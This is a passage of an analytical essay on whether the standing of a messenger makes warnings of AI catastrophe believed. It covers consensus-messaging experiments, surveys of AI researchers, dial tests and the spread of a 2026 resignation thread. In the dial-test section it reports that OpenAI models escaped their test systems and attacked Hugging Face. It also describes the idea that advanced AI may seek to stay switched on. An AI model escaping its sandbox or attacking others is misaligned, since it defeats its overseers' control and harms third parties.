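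The topics differ too. Most adults can form some opinion about whether a political party misused public money, but few can judge whether a new technology could end civilisation. Kumkale and colleagues found that sources matter most to people with no prior opinion, so a label that discredits the source could matter more for warnings of catastrophe. Rivals also repeat a label for years, while Wood's readers saw it once in a headline. These differences are reasons to doubt that Wood's result applies to such warnings, but they are not evidence of a larger effect.

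### "Doomers" in the dispute over AI

Some of the people who use the word "doomer" would gain from weaker regulation of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, have used it for people who work on AI safety. The committees' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. The committees accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, a rival AI company. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI and later launched his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI.

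Sacks's phrase suggests that money is behind the warnings, and AI safety groups do have money. According to the Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, plans to spend $100,000 a month on online videos and similar content. Anthropic's early investors included some of the movement's biggest donors. These facts bear on whether the groups are impartial, but they don't show that the danger isn't real, and the companies that fund the super PACs have at least as much at stake.

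Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the dangers of AI in posts that reached 100 million people. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel called him a "long-time AGI doomer" who had gone public with the help of an organised network skilled at manipulating the media. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Coxon's warning threatened his work. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was "the real thing technically" and that his fears seemed sincere. He mainly objected that the public had heard a misleading story about a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work.

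If Coxon already held these views when he joined the industry, his resignation is weaker evidence that working inside AI companies makes people afraid. But his earlier views don't affect whether he described the companies accurately. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon also gave up his equity in the company to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he does not seem to have resigned for money.

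Other critics disagreed with Coxon without attacking his motives. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of AI companies' claims, argued in *Two dire warnings* (2026) that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon and had said too little about the harm it was already causing. But he still called Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall called the researchers who trade estimates of the chance of extinction a "very, very strange niche community". He also questioned their figures, saying that nobody has a sound method for calculating them. But he thought left-leaning critics who dismissed the warnings as more industry propaganda were relying too much on their existing assumptions.

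Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that everyone was suddenly discussing existential risk, "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists". Small groups had been giving similar warnings for years, which fits the claim that an idea can move from fringe to mainstream while the arguments stay much the same. But AI had also become far more capable in those years, so people could have been responding to new evidence as well as to a new messenger.

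### Groups that deserve the label

Critics of this view reply that some groups are called fringe because their claims are poor. Phrenology is a good example. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Experiments by the philosopher William Hamilton apparently showed that it was larger in women. Gieryn relates that Combe kept the theory and replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. The anatomists were protecting their careers, but they were also right that nobody can read character from bumps on the skull.

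A critic's motives therefore can't show whether the "fringe" label is fair. Combe compared himself to Galileo, whom experts had also rejected, but any group that experts reject can do the same. The doomsday group's four predictions failed, and accusing its critics of serving industry wouldn't change that.

A more useful test is whether a critic's objection would still count if someone else had given the warning. Marcus's complaint about timing would apply equally to a national academy that made the same forecast, but Sacks's remark about an industrial complex would not. Another test is whether people with no reason to fear the warning also reject it. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Brian Merchant, a critic of the big technology companies, states flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity. Yet he thinks that fear of extinction may strengthen the movement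 against those companies. He would benefit if more people believed the warning, so self-interest cannot explain why he rejects it.

Even a fair label can lead people to reject too much. Edinburgh's anatomists kept phrenology out of the city's scientific institutions, but later scientists adopted some of the ideas of its founder, Franz Joseph Gall.

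## Whether endorsement by experts and company leaders makes an alarm believed

A group that rivals have called fringe can seek endorsements from people with better reputations. The nonprofit might ask prominent microbiologists, or even the head of a biotechnology company, to sign its statement about the soil bacterium. If people believe a warning because of the reputation of those behind it, these signatures should make the public take the danger more seriously, as well as attract reporters.

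Researchers have tested this kind of endorsement most thoroughly on climate change, where almost all the relevant scientists agree. There is less evidence on AI. AI researchers disagree about the danger, and some of the best-known people who warn about it run companies that sell AI.

### What people learn when they hear that experts agree

The most familiar consensus message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in which people saw a consensus message once. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations between people who saw the message and people who did not, with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

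The messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55, but their own belief in what the scientists say by only 0.12. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to support a conclusion.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found the same gap among 10,527 people. One group read the 97% figure, another read that figure and also that 88% of surveyed authors of the UN climate panel's reports think climate change is a crisis, and a third read neither. The table lists the effect of the 97% figure alone below the results of the meta-analysis, in a unit nearly the same as Hedges' g. The last column assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.

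| Outcome | Effect | The average person who saw the message scored higher than |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement, 43 experiments | 0.55 | 71% of those who did not |
| Own belief, 43 experiments | 0.12 | 55% |
| Perceived agreement, 27 countries | 0.47 | 68% |
| Own beliefs, 27 countries | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry, 27 countries | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action, 27 countries | No direct effect | |

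Most people, then, accept that scientists agree but change their own minds only a little. An effect of 0.1 could still be useful to a campaign that reaches a whole country with one sentence, but it is much smaller than we would expect if people believed whatever respected experts believe.

The 88% figure is the closest thing in these experiments to an alarm, because it concerns how serious the danger is. Adding it to the 97% figure did not make people more likely to call climate change a crisis, more worried or more supportive of public action than the 97% figure did alone. This may be because they had little to learn from it. Before reading anything, people had underestimated the 88% figure by only 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the 97% figure.

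The 97% message did more to correct the estimates of people who trusted climate scientists less, who also tended to start with lower estimates. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform sceptics, though a sceptic can learn that scientists agree and still think they are wrong.

These effects on belief are much smaller than the advantage of 0.78 that Kumkale and colleagues found for credible sources among people with no prior opinion. This is partly because their experiments compared a credible source with one that lacked credibility, while the experiments here compared a message with no message. Most people have also had years to form a view on climate change. A consensus about the soil bacterium might move readers more, but specialists would first have to study the danger and agree about it.

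### How agreement changes people's view of the experts

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, suggest that a consensus message gives people evidence about both the climate and climate scientists. If 97% of the scientists agree, they might be very good at finding the truth, or they might share a bias.

In a survey of 2,545 Americans, Orchinik and colleagues asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. At each level, people rated their own belief from 0 to 100, along with the skill and bias of the scientists on both sides. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average. At that rate, an increase from 50% to 97% agreement would raise belief by about 11 points. As agreement rose,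 people rated the agreeing scientists as both more skilled and more biased.

Orchinik and colleagues then estimated that 45% of the rise in belief in this group came from people's improved opinion of the scientists, mostly of their skill. The estimate was 40% in a second sample of 521 people and only 9% in a third of 1,446, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The causation might also run the other way, with people judging the scientists to be skilled because they had come to believe in climate change.

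A separate part of the experiment avoids that difficulty. Some people also read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, which did not discuss how likely human-caused climate change was. It raised their belief by a further 2.4 points. A paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect. The first result suggests that an organisation collecting signatures could benefit from adding a line on what the signatories have studied and for how long.

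When the imagined share of scientists who agreed rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of people. Much of this is probably noise, because a two-point rise gives people little reason to change their answer. But people whose belief fell also tended to lower their rating of the agreeing scientists' skill. And across the whole range of figures, about a quarter of people believed less as agreement grew. Some of them may have taken near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

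A reader who learns that a hundred microbiologists expect a bacterium to cause a famine that ends civilisation may become more worried about the bacterium, or she may think less of microbiologists. The more extreme the claim, the more tempted she will be to think less of them, so anyone who endorses a startling warning risks their own reputation.

### The 2023 statement on extinction from AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few members of the public had heard of the centre, so the statement is an unusually clear example of a warning that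 relied on its signatories' reputations rather than its publisher's.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The survey cannot show how much the signatories affected this result. Measuring their effect would require a second group who read the same statement from an unknown sender. Agreeing with the statement is also easier than believing that AI will probably kill everyone, since a person who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably want governments to make preventing it a priority.

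Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed. The table shows their reasons, and some people gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
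| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Distrust of the signatories is not among these themes. The closest is the last, which includes a respondent who thought the people behind the warning had watched too many films. The lack of a theme about distrust counts against the view that reputation decides belief, since people who reject a warning because of its source might be expected to mention the source. But it is not decisive, because people are often unaware of what sways them, and respondents who knew nothing about the signatories could not have objected to them.

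Several answers suggest that the statement's wording caused more doubt than its signatories did. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which the drafters had presumably included to show how serious they were. Some of these people thought AI was worth worrying about, but less than war. Another respondent recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. This respondent treated the new statement as a repeat of an old false alarm, although its signatories had nothing to do with the earlier one.

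### Whether AI researchers agree

A list of signatories shows that some eminent people hold a view, but not what share of their field agrees. For extinction from AI, researchers have produced very different figures.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named an existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

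Earlier surveys by the research group AI Impacts give a different impression. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of the researchers in one survey saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the group's 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. They say that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

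The figures of 3% and 40% can both be accurate. The British researchers let each person name only one worry, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry most about fake news this year. A person can therefore rank a danger low among their worries and still think it is real.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists all the categories from the same survey, most of which she coded herself. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, AI alignment and control for 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together, these four categories would contain up to 10.4% of answers, about as many as malicious use, though one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". But a critic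 could merge other categories just as easily. By her count, nearly a quarter of answers concerned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Field surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, even though they seem to conflict, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

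Respondents fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that they could simply switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the ideas behind the warnings. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are.

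Field takes this to mean that warnings would be more effective if researchers learned the basic concepts first. But people who already find the danger plausible may equally be the ones who read about it. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most had taken part in the same fellowship, so their answers cannot settle which explanation is right. Both surveys also had low response rates (10% for this one and 7.6% for the British one), and AI has become far more capable since the British team did its fieldwork.

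A campaigner can therefore accurately say that three-quarters of AI experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, while a critic can accurately say that only 3% of them name extinction as their main worry. A member of the public who hears both claims learns little about what experts think and still has to decide which speaker to trust.

### Changing the messenger in experiments on AI

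*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied both the content of a message and its source. Participants read a short text about either the environmental benefits of AI, such as more efficient buildings, or its costs, such as the electricity used to train a model. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

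The favourable text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from the scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news outlet. The messenger therefore made almost no difference to the large effect of the content. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a significant difference to only one, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

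This is weaker evidence against the view that reputation decides belief than it looks, because the two messengers were fairly similar. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both groups could attribute the claims to scientists. Neither messenger resembled a group with four failed predictions or an unknown nonprofit. The claims were also ordinary compared with a warning that civilisation might end.

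A Chinese experiment covers a wider range of sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI system. Participants then rated the post's credibility and their own fear of AI. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026 with a description of the design but no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between any two sources. This is enough to detect a gap like the one between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, but the experiment could miss the smaller differences that separate most respectable sources.

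Endorsers might also fear that an exaggerated warning will damage their own credibility. *The hype effect* describes an experiment in which 622 Americans watched one of ten video segments about AI in finance or self-driving cars. The segments varied in how much they exaggerated and whether they predicted good or bad outcomes, but neither had much direct effect on how credible people found the scientists. This is mildly reassuring for scientists who sign alarming statements, though a warning of human extinction is a much bigger claim than an exaggerated report about self-driving cars.

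### Chief executives and the Hugging Face incident

Focus groups provide the most direct comparison between famous endorsers and another kind of evidence. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

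The scripts began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to possible catastrophes and finally to proposals for regulation. In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it, although they run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had hacked their way out of the test systems they were running in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to exploit vulnerable software. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth,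 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

The story had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that people in the first round had dismissed as conjecture or fearmongering now seemed plausible. Engagious had expected to win people over by starting with their present concerns, and had not foreseen needing a real example of harm.

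If this result is right, one concrete event did more to make people believe the warning than three of the most famous people in technology did. That fits Brodeur and colleagues' finding that content matters more than the messenger. It also suggests that a small failure of the same general kind can persuade people in place of the precedent that existential threats lack. It is less clear that it should. An AI system that escapes from a test and attacks a company shows that developers can lose control of a model, but most of the argument that this could lead to extinction has to rest on other grounds.

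The tests were not a controlled experiment, however. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident, and it published neither the dial scores nor the number of participants. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and the second script differed in other ways. It included an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had disliked, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more convincing.

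Participants still had to trust a source. Most were hearing about the incident for the first time, so they had to rely on the script for the fact that it had happened. They readily believed it, perhaps because people can look up a reported event afterwards, unlike an executive's opinion about the future.

In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies, which included an emergency "kill switch" and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An organisation that mainly wants those policies adopted may therefore not need the public to believe its warnings of catastrophe.

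### Warnings from people who sell the product

Conservatives in the first round may have had a particular reason to doubt the executives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning from the AI industry can be "both alarmist and advertising". AI companies need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound powerful. Customers might also infer that software capable of ending civilisation can handle ordinary tasks such as office email. OpenAI and Anthropic had another reason to impress investors, because both were considering selling shares to the public.

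Serazio thinks that warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people who give them intend it, though he accepts that the risks may be real and does not accuse anyone of lying. But he offers no evidence that the warnings have increased sales or investment. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that the companies prefer to promise convenience when they pay for advertising.

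In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says he thinks the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by presenting its leaders as geniuses whose work outsiders cannot understand. By his account, the public is less suspicious of company insiders than of salesmen. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, for example, journalists hardly questioned where his claims came from, because they assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Ball considers this a mistake, and O'Donovan and colleagues would presumably agree, since they advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing.

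The opposite reading is that an executive who says his own product could kill people deserves more trust than an outsider, just as a salesman is usually truthful when he points out a fault in the car he is selling. The executive is speaking against his interest, since the warning may frighten customers and invite regulation.

The right reading depends on what the executive would say if he thought the danger was small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader sees a 1% chance that a company has found serious evidence of danger, and a 60% chance that it would warn the public if it had. If she thinks warnings are good for business, she might expect one in 50% of cases even without such evidence, and hearing a warning should raise her estimate only to about 1.2%. If she thinks warnings are bad for business, and would expect one in just 5% of cases without evidence, her estimate should rise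 to about 11%. Two sensible people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same executive's warning.

None of the experiments on AI varied whether the speaker sacrificed anything by giving a warning. Ridout and colleagues' tests of adverts suggest that an apparent motive reduces trust, but they are not evidence that an apparent sacrifice increases it. Neither reading fully explains the dial tests, because liberals and conservatives heard about the same executives with the same financial interests, but only liberals were persuaded. Political loyalties, or different feelings about large technology companies, may have determined which reading each group preferred.

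Compared with a prediction of extinction, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is easier to see as an admission, because it concerned a failure in OpenAI's own testing and Hugging Face, the victim, could contradict the company's account. Hugging Face had also publicly reported the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility, so people did not have to rely on OpenAI's word that it had happened. A determined cynic could still say that the disclosure advertised how capable the models were.

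Scientists have less commercial interest in endorsing an alarm than chief executives do, but AI scientists have a weaker reputation than other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports on surveys that asked American adults to judge scientists on their credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct themselves and benefit to society. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Their opinion did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain their negative view.

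The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of climate scientists. A statement signed by AI researchers might therefore meet less partisan resistance than one that relies on three famous executives. The doubts about prudence are harder to interpret, because someone who thinks AI scientists are careless has a reason to distrust their judgement but also a reason to believe their warning that what they are building could get out of hand.

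## Which warnings about AI spread between 2000 and 2026, and who gave them

People of very different standing have given similar warnings about AI since 2000, and some drew a hundred times as many views as others. Unlike in an experiment that changes only the name on a warning, these cases also differed in other ways. Until 2023, the most eminent people broadly had the largest audiences, as we would expect if standing decided which warnings people heard. But in September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic drew far more attention than several more senior people had.

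### From online essays to a bestseller

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the creation of advanced AI. Within a few years he came to fear the technology, and the institute spent the rest of the decade warning about it, largely in online essays. Programmers and amateur philosophers read the essays, but most AI researchers did not. When Karnofsky assessed the institute in 2012, he counted its lack of impressive endorsements against it.

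Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it, and Musk told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Stephen Hawking told the BBC the same year that AI could end the human race. The institute had been making similar arguments for about a decade, so this is the closest example in this history of more prestigious people repeating an existing warning. But Karnofsky thought Bostrom made the case more clearly than the institute had. AI was also improving quickly by 2014, which gave people a new reason to take the subject seriously, whoever raised it.

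In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that ChatGPT was only five months old and there was no public backlash against AI to help Hinton, so his warning had to persuade people on its merits. His reputation also gave it weight. Later that month, he and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

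One of the most widely discussed warnings of 2025 came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with only a handful of staff. In April it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research. In one of its two endings, the resulting AI kills almost everyone. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. The organisation was new, but the people behind the story already had audiences. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had resigned from OpenAI over safety the year before, and Scott Alexander, who helped to write the story, was a popular blogger.

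In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had already made a similar case on a free web page, *The Problem*. Newspapers review books but seldom web pages, however, and a large publisher could bring the argument to people who would never have looked for it.

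Reviewers of the book at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, wrote that they were qualified to assess only the claims in a chapter about how people play down catastrophic risks. People outside the institute's field were finally listening to it, but its technical argument was as hard for them to check as it had been in the 2000s.

Both cases support the view that the main problem for small organisations is the lack of an audience. To reach a vice-president or a bestseller list, the nonprofits had to find a writer or publisher who already had readers, but they did not have to become large or respectable first.

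### Five warnings from inside the industry

People who work at AI companies have given several public warnings since 2023, often as they resigned. The table compares five of them.

| Date | Messenger | Warning | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | General AI may be much closer than he had thought | Newspaper interview, with no view count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of an OpenAI safety team, on resigning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
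| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, on resigning | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive | The world lacks the tools to slow AI development if it needs to | Open letter, with no single view count |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, on resigning | Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million views |

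Coxon's first post had more than 90 million views within a day, according to a TIME interview that The Bhutanese republished. Fortune (2026) put the count at over 150 million on 10 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives 169 million for the morning of 13 September, and the copy of the post that Osterhout (2026) reproduced two days later in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* has the same figure.

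The counts for Leike and Sharma are less certain. Both come from Lichtenberg's article in Fortune. According to a note on it, Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research and an editor verified the facts. paddo gives the same counts but cites Fortune for other details, so may have taken the counts from there too. Only a very large error would change the comparison, though. Even if Leike's post had five times as many views as Lichtenberg reports, Coxon's would still have had more than five times as many as Leike's.

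View counts do not show how many people read a post, though, because X, the social network where Coxon posted, can count the same person more than once, and many users will have scrolled past without reading. Coxon also did not explicitly mention extinction in the first post. He raised that danger later in the thread, writing that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that later post had 24.1 million views by 10 September, about four times Leike's total but a small fraction of the headline figure.

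Leike's post was less like Coxon's than Lichtenberg's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. Leike's best-known line was a complaint about one company's priorities, and Sharma's left the peril unspecified. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the least similar. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but did not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

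Given the standing of its signatories, the letter should have had the largest effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. The letter had 1,134 names on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 five days later (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a count in which the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Many of the other employees may not have seen the letter or may have avoided signing things in public, so the low shares don't mean that they disagreed.

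Coxon had much less standing. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, for three years, mostly at OpenAI. paddo cites a report that he joined Anthropic only in July 2026. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's reply had 20,300 views in the copy that Osterhout reproduced, so very few of the people who saw the warning can have seen his objection.

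### Why Coxon's post spread further

Working inside the industry cannot explain the difference, because all five warnings came from insiders. According to TIME's interview with Coxon, however, many of the best-known researchers to leave with a warning had worked on safety, whereas he had helped to make the models more capable. A sceptic can discount a safety researcher's warning because her job exists only if people think AI is dangerous, but Coxon was condemning his own work. He also gave up equity that was two months from vesting, and told Mills that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the suspicion that AI companies' warnings are advertising, at least as far as his own motives go.

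paddo thinks the reach came from colleagues who confirmed the account. The earlier resignations, by paddo's account, had met with silence from inside the companies. This time Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within a decade. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views by 10 September, more than the post he was answering. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and so did several current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

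The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, early enough to have helped it spread. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, joined in about sixteen hours after the first post, when it must already have had tens of millions of views. People are more likely to comment on something many others are already discussing, so the confirmations were probably a result of the post's popularity as well as a cause. Amodei's support came too late to matter much. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but the post already had 169 million views that morning.

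Coxon also had help from the press. paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread began, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considers this a normal press embargo, and it probably was. The interview gave a little-known researcher a famous newspaper's audience. But The New York Times covered Hinton in 2023, so coverage in a major newspaper doesn't guarantee this kind of response on its own.

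Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI companies need. Americans were split evenly three ways on them until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already resent an industry may be more willing to believe that it is endangering them.

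This could help explain why Coxon did better than Leike, who resigned before the backlash, or Sharma, who resigned as it began. It cannot explain why he did better than the July letter, which appeared when opposition was already strong. Campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction also have less in common than outsiders might expect. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes how the audience at a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of technology companies, laughed when Wennerberg asked why the two groups seemed so disconnected.

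The Hugging Face breach in July had made loss of control easier to imagine, and Nolan reports that it alarmed people inside and outside the companies. The letter appeared only days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Coxon posted about six weeks later. If fresh alarm had been the main cause, the letter should have benefited more than Coxon's post.

The letter and the thread differed most in how they were written. More than a thousand people had to agree on the letter, and Nolan describes its language as careful and slightly vague. Coxon named two companies and accused them of gambling with people's lives. His thread also told an easy-to-follow story about a young man who gave up a well-paid job because he was frightened. These differences probably help explain how far each warning spread, but five warnings that vary at least this much are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

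Seniority did not determine the size of the audience. The employers' names may still have mattered, because every messenger in the table had worked for a company that most followers of technology news would recognise. The Wall Street Journal might not have contacted someone from an unknown firm who posted the same words.

### Cascades, and why reach is not evidence

Luck may also have played a large part. In an information cascade, people copy what others have done instead of relying on their own judgement, so a few early reactions can decide what everyone else does. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and people see it one at a time. Each person has a private hunch about it that is right 60% of the time. After seeing what everyone before them did, each person shares or dismisses the warning, following their own hunch if the evidence is evenly balanced.

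If the first two people share the warning, the third knows that both had hunches in its favour. Even if her own hunch is against it, she is outnumbered, so she shares it too, and everyone after her does the same for the same reason. A million people may end up sharing the warning, but they have added nothing to the first two hunches. The chance that the warning is true is

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

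whether two people have shared it or a million. If the first two people had happened to have the opposite hunches, the same warning would have gone nowhere. Real users of X don't queue up in this way, but the example shows how two equally good warnings could have very different fates.

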